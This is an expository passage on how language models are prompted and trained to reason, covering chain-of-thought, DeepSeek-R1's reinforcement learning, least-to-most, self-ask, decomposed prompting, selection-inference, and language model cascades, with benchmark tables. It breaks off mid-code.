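By 2024 chain-of-thought prompting was the default way to test reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which tasks it had helped with. They found 110 papers from three conferences that compared it with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking the state of a system, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. A chain of thought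 also costs more to produce because the output is longer.

Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The mask problem is the kind that chain of thought helps with. They split such problems into planning, which here means arriving at the expression 12 × 24 − 75 − 2 × 75, and execution, which means calculating its value. Chains of thought helped mostly with execution, which a conventional solver did better than the model.

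Exemplars have lost most of their value for stronger models. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open-weight models of up to 72 billion weights on GSM8K and a harder set called MATH. All their prompts included an instruction to reason step by step, so they measured only what exemplars add to it. Recent models did as well or better without exemplars once a scoring error was fixed. Exemplars had seemed to help because the scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, while models without exemplars put their answer in a box, as instructed, and sometimes kept writing. Replacing half the words in the largest model's exemplars with "XXX" reduced its accuracy little or not at all. Older models such as Llama 2, and very small ones, still gained from exemplars.

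Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, also tried giving models the question and nothing else. Mathstral is a model tuned for mathematics, and the other two are general-purpose. For the rows with exemplars, these are the best GSM8K scores over several set-ups:

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
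| Exemplars written by people | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Exemplars written by the model itself | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |

Mathstral did almost ten points worse with human exemplars than with no help. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model that already has its own way of reasoning, and the better results from self-written exemplars support this explanation. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, which they report lost about five points, but only one with their best combination of prompt and scoring. Llama, which often gave an answer before working through the problem, still gained 14 points from being told to think.

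Even when given only the question, these small models score well above the 56.9% that PaLM reached with 540 billion weights and eight exemplars. But all three models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the much larger models in use in late 2026.

### From prompting to training

The bare question is enough because developers now train models to reason step by step. At first they did this by fine-tuning on worked solutions. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1 as a model that had learned to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes attempts, and those that earn a reward become more likely. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick.

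OpenAI published few details of the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own much more fully in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions, partly because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back. It used a fixed prompt to have the model write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer. The prompt contained no exemplars or advice on how to reason.

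For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. A program rewarded those with the right final answer, and gave a further reward for using the markers properly. Each output i then received a score for how its reward rᵢ compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of 16 outputs on the mask problem end in 63, the right answer. Leaving aside the reward for format, those 4 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. The program doesn't check the steps, so an output that reached 63 through two mistakes that cancelled out would get the same reward as one with correct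 steps.

After 10,400 rounds of this, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had shown it how to do these things, although its pretraining data may well have included examples.

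A person wrote the steps in Wei and colleagues' exemplars, but in this experiment people supplied only questions and correct answers. The resulting reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released version, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but the model slightly less accurate.

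## Least-to-most prompting and other ways of asking subquestions

A chain of thought mixes planning with calculation, so the model may be halfway through the arithmetic before it has identified what other information it needs. During 2022, several groups had models write out the subquestions as a separate output, which a program could read and act on. Each subquestion could then go to a separate call, which brought prompting closer to what Ought had tried with people.

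### One call to split, more calls to answer

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) named the method after a teaching technique that gives a student a progressive series of prompts. The method has two stages and needs no training. The first prompt contains a few examples of problems broken into subquestions, followed by the new problem, and the model replies with a list of subquestions for that problem. A program then makes one call for each subquestion, in order, ending with the original question. The prompt for each of these calls contains examples of solved subquestions, the problem, the subquestions answered so far with their answers, and the next question.

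For the clinic's masks, the calls might go like this:

| Call | What is new in the prompt | Likely output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exemplars of how to split a problem, then the masks problem | How many masks did the clinic order? How many did it use in the two weeks? |
| 2 | Exemplars of solved subquestions, the problem and the first subquestion | 12 × 24 = 288 |
| 3 | The first answer and the second subquestion | 75 + 2 × 75 = 225 |
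| 4 | The second answer and the original question | 288 − 225 = 63 |

The arithmetic is the same as in a chain of thought. But each call answers only one small subquestion, and the model chooses the subquestions before it calculates anything.

### Problems longer than the exemplars

Wei and colleagues' last-letter task had exposed a weakness in chain-of-thought prompting, because accuracy fell once names were longer than those in the exemplars. Zhou and colleagues made the task harder, with lists of up to twelve words. The first call turns a list into a series of growing ones: the first two words, the first three, and so on. One exemplar for the later calls shows that "think, machine" gives "ke". The other starts from "ke" and adds the last letter of "learning" to get "keg". These are the scores for Codex on 500 lists of each length, not counting the exemplars that show how to split a list:

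| Prompt | Exemplars | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 2 | 84.2% | 50.2% | 31.8% |
| Chain of thought | 8 | 91.0% | 56.8% | 38.4% |
| Least-to-most | 2 | 94.0% | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| Least-to-most | 4 | 96.0% | 84.6% | 76.6% |

A chain of thought for twelve words has to join twelve letters at once, though the exemplars joined only two or three. With least-to-most prompting, nearly every call takes a known string and adds one letter, as the second exemplar does, so a longer list just means more calls of the same kind. Calls still fail occasionally, mostly by dropping or doubling a letter. A success rate of about 97% per call would produce the 74% accuracy over eleven calls.

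The gain was even larger on SCAN, which tests whether a model can translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. In its length split, the test sequences are longer than the training ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "look around right thrice and walk twice", which the method splits into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model translates each part with the earlier translations in its prompt. With 8 exemplars for splitting and 14 for translating, Codex got 99.7% of the length split right. With the same 14 translation exemplars and no splitting, chain-of-thought prompting got 16.2%, slightly less than direct prompting's 16.7%.

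Specialised systems had solved SCAN before, but only after training on more than 15,000 examples. Still, 22 exemplars help more than one might expect, because a grammar of only 20 rules generates every SCAN command, and Zhou and colleagues chose the translation exemplars to cover the meaning of every rule. The model had to apply rules from the exemplars in longer combinations.

The results on school mathematics are much less impressive. On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues gave Codex a single exemplar, a two-step problem about apples. The model listed its subquestions and answered them in one call, then gave the final answer in a short second call.

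| Steps in the expected solution | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| 5 or more | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| All problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |

Almost all of the gain from least-to-most prompting is on problems with at least five steps. When the researchers wrote better prompts with several exemplars and used a separate model call to split each problem into subquestions, least-to-most prompting scored 68.0% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 68.6%. Most test problems were then as short as the exemplars or shorter, so the method lost its main advantage, which is solving problems longer than the exemplars.

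Length is only part of the explanation, because how hard a problem is to split also matters. Every list of words can be split the same way, but each math word problem needs its own split. On DROP, a set of questions about short passages that often require counting or subtraction, least-to-most prompting scored 73.4% on passages about American football and 82.5% on the others, compared with 59.6% and 74.8% for chain-of-thought prompting. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to most DROP questions being trivial to split.

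### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

A model may know that Nikola Tesla died at 86, and that element 86 is radon, yet fail when a user asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap in 2022. It is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those for which it can answer every part:

gap = 1 − P(combined answer right | every part right).

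The survey *Augmented Language Models* (2023) describes a test of GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts. Larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining the ones they recalled.

More recent measurements are a little more encouraging. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used 100 questions from each of four tasks, such as going from a book's title to the year its author was born. They gave ten examples as bare question-and-answer pairs, while Press and colleagues used full sentences.

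| Models compared | Gap for the first | Gap for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size, and Llama 3 did not improve at all between 70 billion and 405 billion weights. In this test, the second model in each of the last two rows reasons in text for up to 2,000 tokens before it answers. That probably explains much of the improvement in those rows, though OpenAI has not published enough about o4-mini to rule out other causes.

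A transformer's fixed depth may be one reason for the gap. To answer in a single pass, the network has to find Tesla's age in one layer and then look up the element in a later one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work showing that the linking fact often appears inside the network but the higher layers fail to use it. Once the model has written "86", looking up the element is an ordinary one-step question.

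Press and colleagues' remedy, self-ask prompting, makes the model write that number down. The exemplars show a model stating a follow-up question, answering it, and repeating this until it writes "So the final answer is:". For Tesla, the follow-up questions would be how old he was when he died and which element has atomic number 86. The model does all this in one call, as in a chain of thought, but the fixed phrases mark where each subquestion starts and ends, so a program can pick one out and, for instance, send it to a search engine. According to the survey, self-ask did better than a chain of thought on the datasets Press and colleagues built.

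Strong models now depend less on written steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models that had to answer without writing any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-fact questions and 3.9% of three-fact questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Gemini's scores are less certain, because its reasoning can't be switched off and some of it may have gone undetected. Gemini got these scores with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question as filler, and scored 46% and 18% without them. Meaningless tokens, which did not help LaMDA in 2022, now help some models. Every model tested was at or near chance on four-fact questions.

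Asking subquestions cannot help with facts that a model never learned. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared asking models a question directly with giving them correct, prewritten subquestions, either all in one call or one per call. The subquestions did help models say "I don't know".

### Subtasks with prompts of their own

Least-to-most prompting uses the same exemplars for every subquestion. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of subtask its own prompt, much as a programmer writes separate functions. A model called the decomposer writes the next subquestion and labels it with the name of a subtask. A handler, usually another prompt with its own exemplars, answers the subquestion. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes text between the two until the decomposer writes an end marker.

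Suppose the task is to take the fourth letter of each word in "Herbert Alexander Simon" and join them with spaces:

1. The decomposer asks for the words, and a handler for splitting text returns "Herbert", "Alexander" and "Simon".
2. The decomposer asks for the fourth letter of each, and the controller sends three separate questions to a handler for finding letters.
3. The decomposer asks for the results to go together with spaces, and a joining handler returns "b x o".

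The GPT-3 model they used was bad at the second step, even with many exemplars. So they turned that handler into a small decomposer, which has the splitting handler list the letters with their positions and then has another handler pick out the fourth. The top-level prompt didn't change. The exemplars used lists of three words, but the system's accuracy stayed close to 100% on lists of four and five. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts did worse on these longer lists, even when they described the same procedure step by step. The model followed the procedure more reliably when each part had its own prompt than when a single prompt covered all of it.

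A decomposer can also pass parts of a task back to itself. Khot and colleagues used this to reverse lists, a task for which two of the three people who wrote exemplars for Wei and colleagues could not write ones that worked. The decomposer cuts a list in half, reverses each half, and joins the halves in the opposite order. It splits each half the same way until the pieces are about three items long, short enough for an ordinary chain of thought. With this method an older GPT-3 model could reverse lists well beyond the three to five items in its exemplars, while a chain of thought alone did not generalise to longer lists at all.

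They achieved one of their largest gains by changing how the answer was extracted, with little change to the reasoning. They replaced a program that looked for the words "answer is" with a handler that read the finished chain of thought and extracted the answer. Accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on MultiArith and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K. An extra call can therefore raise a score just by fixing the format, so when a method with many calls beats a method with one, better reasoning may not be the cause.

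### Who chooses the split and what each call sees

*Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, in which the model alternates between asking one subquestion and answering it, using a separate call for each.

| Method | Who chooses the split | What the model sees when answering a subquestion | Can the plan change midway? |
|---|---|---|---|
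| Chain of thought | The model, as it writes | Everything so far | Yes |
| Least-to-most | The model, in its first call | The problem and all earlier subquestions and answers | No |
| Self-ask | The model, one subquestion at a time | Everything so far | Yes |
| Successive prompting | The model, one subquestion per call | The passage and the current subquestion | Yes |
| Decomposed Prompting | The model, using subtasks that a person has defined | The current subquestion and exemplars for that subtask | Yes |

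In all of them, people also influence the split through the exemplars they write.

A plan that can change is useful when the right question depends on an earlier answer. Suppose the task is to find who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football game. The first subquestion from Dua and colleagues' system is what all the field goals in that half were, and the answer is 12, 42 and 33 yards. The next is which of these is largest, and the last is who kicked the 42-yard field goal, which the system could not have written without the earlier answers. Dua and colleagues tested the method on DROP with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The method scored 29.9 on a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with the right answer, against 27.6 for a chain of thought and 24.9 for direct answers. Using a calculator for the arithmetic raised its score to 31.9. All of these scores are low, and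 the model was small even for 2022.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy falls when a model answers subquestions with limited context. They tested a model from the Claude 1.3 family on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It scored 79.7% with exemplars but no written reasoning, and 86.0% with a chain of thought. When it wrote subquestions and answers in one continuous text, it scored 85.6%, so the question format itself barely lowered accuracy. When each subquestion went to a fresh call that contained neither the original question nor the other answers, the score fell to 81.8%, keeping about a third of the gain from a chain of thought.

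Part of the difficulty is writing subquestions that make sense on their own. "How many did it use in the second week?" can't be answered in a call whose prompt leaves out the masks problem, so the model has to write "What is twice 75?" instead. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept adding exemplars to their prompt partly because the model failed to write self-contained subquestions. Ought's volunteers worked under the same restriction.

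### When the split is wrong

Poor subquestions cause a larger share of failures on some tasks than on others. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person wrote the subquestions, Codex could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had previously missed. This did not surprise them, since splitting a problem correctly more or less solves it. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about whether a model could have found those splits by itself. On DROP, where splitting is easier, they read 20 failures. In 13 the model gave a wrong answer to a reasonable subquestion, in 4 the split was bad, and in 3 the dataset's own answer was wrong. Dua and colleagues sorted 50 failures of their prompted system and attributed 30% to a wrong subquestion, 40% to a wrong answer to a simple question, and 28% to types of reasoning that their examples had not covered.

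Some bad splits are easy to spot. When given a question about how many cities a French captain destroyed on the way to Constantinople, Codex generated a single subquestion that restated the original in a different order. Exemplars for one kind of split also tend not to work for other kinds. According to Zhou and colleagues, a prompt for splitting word problems doesn't help with "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where the useful subquestions are when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared.

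A question can also be split more finely than necessary. Dua and colleagues advise against splitting a question that the model can already answer directly, so the right size for a subquestion depends on the model and changes as models improve.

Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a model splits the masks problem like this:

- How many masks did the clinic order? 12 × 24 = 288.
- How many did it use in the second week? 2 × 75 = 150.
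- What is 288 minus 150? 138.

The model answers each subquestion correctly, but the subquestions leave out the 75 masks from the first week, and the clinic actually has 63 left. In least-to-most prompting, the last call contains the whole problem, so the model may still notice the omission. If a separate handler does the subtraction, as in Decomposed Prompting, its prompt doesn't include the first week.

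Something similar happened in one of Dua and colleagues' examples. The question was in which two quarters of a game Stephen Gostkowski kicked exactly one field goal. The model generated subquestions about which quarters he scored in and how long his kicks were, but none about how many he made in each quarter, and it answered "38 and 24".

*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) lists missing steps as one of three common errors after "Let's think step by step", along with wrong calculations and misread questions. Its prompt tells the model to write a plan that divides up the whole task before carrying it out, and this beat the simpler instruction on ten datasets. A reader can compare a written plan with the problem, but the plan can still leave out a step, as the list above leaves out the first week. Someone who checks that list line by line will approve every line and miss the absent 75 masks.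 To find them, the checker has to see whether the subquestions cover the whole original problem.

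## Selection-inference: separate calls for choosing facts and drawing conclusions

A model writing a chain of thought can read the whole prompt at every step, including the question, so a reader can't tell which facts a given line depends on, or whether the model had already reached an answer and wrote the line to fit it. Selection-inference limits what each call can read. One call chooses a few facts from the problem, and a second draws a conclusion from those facts alone. A program then adds the conclusion to the list of facts for the next round. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins developed the method at the AI lab DeepMind and described it in *Selection-Inference* (2023), first posted in May 2022.

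### How a round works

Suppose the question is whether Mira can enter the isolation ward, and the problem supplies five facts:

1. Mira is a nurse.
2. All nurses are immune to measles.
3. Mira has a key card.
4. Anyone who is immune to measles and has a key card can enter the isolation ward.
5. All nurses wear blue.

| Round | The selection call reads | It chooses | The inference call writes |
|---|---|---|---|
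| 1 | The question and facts 1 to 5 | Facts 2 and 1 | Mira is immune to measles (now fact 6) |
| 2 | The question and facts 1 to 6 | Facts 4, 6 and 3 | Mira can enter the isolation ward |

If Cₜ stands for the facts available in round t and q for the question, each round does the following:

sₜ = Select(Cₜ, q), iₜ = Infer(sₜ), Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {iₜ}.

The question appears in the first expression but not in the second, so the inference call can't use it to steer its conclusion toward a particular answer. Fact 5 is irrelevant. If the selection call had paired it with fact 1, the inference call would have written "Mira wears blue", which is true but doesn't help answer the question. The program would still have all the original facts, so a later round could select more useful ones. In one of Creswell and colleagues' examples, a system working out the colour of a lion first concluded that swans are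 often gray, then that lions are often white.

Both calls use the same pretrained model, with different examples in the prompt. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts. So they had the model score every fact in the problem by how likely it was to come next in the text, and took the highest-scoring one. The program repeats this until it has enough facts for the round. The program runs for a fixed number of rounds and takes the last conclusion as the answer.

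### Results with a small model

Creswell and colleagues first tested models on 46 reasoning tasks without selection-inference. The models were good at drawing a single conclusion but did worse when a problem contained irrelevant facts or needed more steps. Even the largest model, with 280 billion weights, averaged only 13.6% above chance on the 38 multiple-choice tasks.

They then tried selection-inference on ten tasks. Five came from bAbI, a set of very short stories and puzzles about people, objects and animals. The other five came from ProofWriter, where the task is to decide whether a statement is true, given facts and rules such as "If someone is nice then they are kind". Each prompt had five examples, and the model had to write the answer itself.

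| Method | 7 billion weights | 280 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.94% | 33.84% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-inference | 58.75% | not reported |

Selection-inference raised the small model's score from 2.94% to 58.75%, higher than that of a model 40 times its size. But this increase overstates the improvement in reasoning, because answers in the wrong form counted as wrong. When the small model only had to rank the possible answers, it scored 59.21% without writing any steps.

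The scoring on ProofWriter also helped selection-inference. A program labeled a statement false unless one of the system's conclusions matched it, so a run that derived nothing useful was still right whenever the statement was false. Selection-inference scored 57.93% on these tasks, not far above the 50% that a system deriving nothing would score if half the statements were false. The small model scored 15.73% with chain-of-thought prompting, so this rule apparently wasn't used to score those answers.

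The reasoning traces are better evidence. Two of the researchers rated 50 from each bAbI task. In each pair of figures below, chain of thought comes first and selection-inference second:

| bAbI task | Uses only facts in the problem | Suitable choice of facts | Conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories needing one fact | 82% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 52% / 96% |
| Stories needing two facts | 68% / 100% | 12% / 24% | 16% / 24% |
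| Stories needing three facts | 6% / 100% | 4% / 12% | 2% / 2% |
| Deduction | 62% / 100% | 68% / 100% | 68% / 100% |
| Induction | 42% / 100% | 52% / 62% | 52% / 58% |

The 100% scores in the first column follow from the design, which only lets the model select facts given in the problem. A chain of thought can misstate those facts. In one problem, Julius is a frog, Greg is a white frog and Brian is a green rhino, but the model wrote that Brian was a frog and concluded that Julius was green. Selection-inference can't make that mistake, but on the stories needing three facts it hardly ever chose the right ones, and its conclusions almost never followed from the ones it chose.

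Fine-tuning also showed that choosing facts was harder than drawing conclusions. On ProofWriter, the inference model passed 99% accuracy after 300 training steps. The selection model trained for 40,000 steps and reached above 80% on most problem lengths, but did worse on longer proofs. Using both fine-tuned models raised the system's score to 78.95%. The first step of a long proof is hard to choose because its value depends on much later steps.

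### Stopping, and searching for a better trace

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, added a way to stop and a way to compare possible steps. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights for each component's job. The selection model now writes only labels, such as "sent 4", and a program replaces each label with the fact it refers to.

A component called the halter decides when to stop. For a multiple-choice question, it works in two stages after each round:

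1. The first prompt contains the question and the latest conclusion, and asks whether the model knows the answer. If it replies "No", the system runs another round.
2. If it replies "Yes", a second prompt gives the conclusion and the answer options but leaves out the question. The model picks the option that most closely matches the conclusion.

For Mira, the halter should output "No" for "Mira is immune to measles" and "Yes" for the next conclusion. The second prompt leaves out the question so that the model can't answer it from memory. If the halter doesn't output "Yes" within the allowed number of rounds, the system returns "Unknown".

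The value function is a model that estimates the probability that the latest step in an unfinished trace is correct. A step counts as correct only if it is logically valid and lies on the shortest proof, so "Mira wears blue" would be incorrect. To make incorrect examples for training, Creswell and Shanahan took a correct step, replaced one of its facts with a random one, and had the inference model write a conclusion from the altered facts.

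These scores guide a beam search, which keeps several traces going at once. For example, the system might propose three first steps and keep the best two. It would then propose three continuations of each, keep the best two of the six, and repeat this until both traces halt.

Creswell and Shanahan tested the system on ProofWriter and on school science questions that came with a list of facts. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model to write whole proofs, without separating selection from inference.

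| System | ProofWriter, all | ProofWriter, five steps | Science, relevant facts only | Science, with irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer together | 65.4% | 60.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Proof only, with halter and search | 85.4% | 56.8% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-inference, with halter | 78.3% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| Selection-inference, with halter and search | 88.1% | 63.4% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

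Search helped most on five-step proofs and on questions with irrelevant facts, where there are more ways to go wrong. Separating selection from inference made less difference to accuracy. With the same halter and search, the proof-only model did nearly as well, and better on the last task. The separation mattered more for the traces, since on that last task the proof-only model with search made up facts in 40% of problems and selection-inference did so in none.

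### Is the trace faithful by construction?

Creswell and Shanahan define a trace as connected if every fact it selects comes from the problem or from an earlier conclusion. A connected trace is valid if each conclusion follows logically from the facts selected for it. The design ensures a connected trace except when the model occasionally produces output in the wrong format. They acknowledge that the trace may still be invalid, because a language model can draw a bad conclusion. Given the right facts, their inference model was almost perfect on ProofWriter. On the science questions, only 64% of its conclusions passed an automatic check for similarity to the expected one.

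One of the fine-tuned traces in *Selection-Inference* contains an invalid inference. The selection consists of the rule that if Erin is smart and rough, then Erin is white, and the facts that Erin is green and rough. The inference model generates the conclusion that Erin is white, although nothing in the problem says that Erin is smart. The step is invalid even though every selected fact is genuine and the conclusion happens to be true under another rule, which makes all rough things white.

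Restricting the inputs also doesn't stop an inference call from using knowledge from training. In another trace, the question is how long the Earth takes to go round the Sun. The inference model received two facts: the Sun is a star, and a planet takes one planetary year to go round its star. It wrote that "a complete revolution of the sun around the earth takes one solar year". Neither fact mentions the Earth, and the call's input didn't include the question, so the mention of the Earth must have come from the model's training. The output also reversed the orbit, but the next round corrected this and gave the answer as a year.

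That leak is visible because the trace is wrong. In Mira's case, a model might conclude that a nurse is immune to measles because it learned in training that hospitals usually require immunity. With fact 2 in the prompt, the trace would look the same whether or not the model had used the rule.

Similarly, a trace records which facts the selection call picked but not why. The call reads the question and, for the science questions, the answer options, so it could be biased towards one option from the start and pick facts that lead to it.

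The restriction makes the final answer depend more on the supplied facts. When Creswell and Shanahan replaced the facts for science questions with those from unrelated problems, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4% for selection-inference without search. It fell only from 64.6% to 30.0% for the model that wrote its proof and answer together, so that model was answering many questions without the relevant facts. This is good evidence about the system's answers as a whole, but testing whether a particular written step reflects what the model did takes other experiments, such as changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes.

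The design lets a person check each conclusion against the two or three facts that the call received, correct any bad conclusion and rerun the later rounds. But someone who checks only whether each conclusion follows from those facts would approve "Mira wears blue".

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Valid but useless steps were also a common reason for failure in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) generated a set of deduction problems called PrOntoQA, mostly about invented categories, so that a model couldn't rely on memory. A typical rule is "Every impus is a dumpus". The sentences are simple enough for a program to translate each line of the model's reasoning into logic and check it.

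Several versions of GPT-3, each given eight examples, attempted proofs of one, three and five steps. Only the strongest version did better than chance. On the five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of its steps followed strictly from the stated rules. When a proof failed, the first step off the correct path was usually valid but led away from the goal.

In one problem, the model had to say whether Alex was hot. It correctly worked out that Alex was a dumpus, and then needed only the rule that no dumpus is hot. Instead it used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses, and followed that path until it ran out of rules. It then invented a rule, reasoned in a circle and finished with "Alex is feisty. True". A checker looking for invalid steps would have found the invented rule, but the proof had gone wrong two steps earlier, when the model chose the vumpus rule.

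When the categories were real and the rules true, the model did much better, and its accuracy didn't fall when the number of steps rose from three to five. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, which let the model skip steps.

They also tried two remedies on the harder version of the five-step problems, where the model normally got 54.5% of proofs right. Sampling 40 chains of thought and choosing the proof with the highest total probability gave 56%. Exemplars that showed a search going down a wrong path and recovering gave 55%. On problems it got wrong, the model tended to assign a higher probability to the wrong proof than to the right one, so searching for more probable proofs wouldn't help. A value function like Creswell and Shanahan's avoids this problem because it is trained separately to score whether steps belong in a proof.

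### How newer models do

PrOntoQA's released problems stop at four or five steps, according to *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), so recent tests use longer ones. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied how far ahead a model must look to tell which first step is right, using puzzles about finding a path through a network and the same puzzles reworded as proofs.

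On an older set of path puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length, scored 99% and 96%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which were not, scored 75% and 79%. But those puzzles require looking ahead fewer than two steps on average. On new puzzles that required looking ahead between 2 and 800 steps, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the puzzles were complex enough. Models also failed on long chains with only one possible path, so bad choices between steps can't fully explain the failures. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that most of the real-world examples they examined, including mathematical proofs, were within the range that reasoning models could handle, though some were far beyond it.

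The range has since grown. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) used true-or-false problems based on Prolog, a programming language for logic. Most models' accuracy fell sharply after a depth of 10 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate up to 12 steps and fell steeply between 14 and 16, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 and declined at 20 to 22. The test didn't include the strongest models available by late 2026.

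Models now choose their steps very well on some shorter proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a problem for which GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok-4 all found the same short proof, simpler than the one from Vampire, a conventional theorem-proving program. GPT-5.1's proof was also correct, but much longer and more convoluted.

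## Model calls as probabilistic programs

Selection-inference alternates two kinds of call, least-to-most prompting uses one call per subquestion, and a verifier needs another call to score each solution. Researchers had described each technique in its own terms. In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed describing them all as programs, which they called language model cascades. Each call samples a string from a probability distribution, and the program connects the calls with ordinary loops and conditions.

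### Random variables, conditioning and graphs

A random variable is an uncertain quantity with a probability for each value it might take. Conditioning means taking a fact about the outcome as given, discarding the possibilities it rules out, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A probabilistic programming language is a programming language with commands for defining random variables and conditioning on them.

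*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that flips two coins, X and Y, and sets Z to true if at least one lands heads. Each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. If the program also contains the command observe(Y), which keeps only the outcomes where Y is heads, two outcomes remain, each with probability 1/2. If it observes Z instead, three outcomes remain, each with probability 1/3, and the probability that X is heads rises to 2/3. The programmer writes only the flips and the observation, and a separate part of the system calculates the 2/3, a step called inference.

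A graphical model is a drawing of the same kind of structure. Each random variable is a node, with an arrow into it from each variable that its distribution depends on. Here the arrows run from X to Z and from Y to Z. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value, given the values of the variables with arrows into it.

In a cascade, the values are strings and a language model supplies the probabilities.

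### Summing over reasoning traces

Let Q be a question, T a reasoning trace and A an answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the trace depends on the question, and the answer depends on both. The probability of a particular trace and answer together is p(T | Q) · p(A | Q, T). To find how likely an answer is by any route, one adds up all the traces that could lead to it:

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(T | Q) · p(A | Q, T).

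This is called marginalising over T. Suppose that a model given the problem about the clinic's masks only ever writes one of three traces, and that each trace settles the answer:

| Trace | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the first week: 288 − 150 | 40% | 138 |
| Subtracts 75, then 150 | 35% | 63 |
| Adds 75 and 150, then subtracts 225 | 25% | 63 |

The most likely trace ends in 138, but the most likely answer is 63, with a probability of 60%. Nobody can sum over every possible string with a real model. Dohan and colleagues note that the most common approach was to find one highly likely trace and treat it as the only one, which gives the wrong answer in this example. Sampling several traces and taking the most common answer comes closer to the sum.

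### The other techniques in this notation

Chain-of-thought prompting can be written as a very short program. In the pseudocode below, `sample` builds a prompt from the strings it receives, runs the model and returns the generated text. The first string names the variable.

```
def chain_of_thought(question):
    trace  = sample("trace", question)
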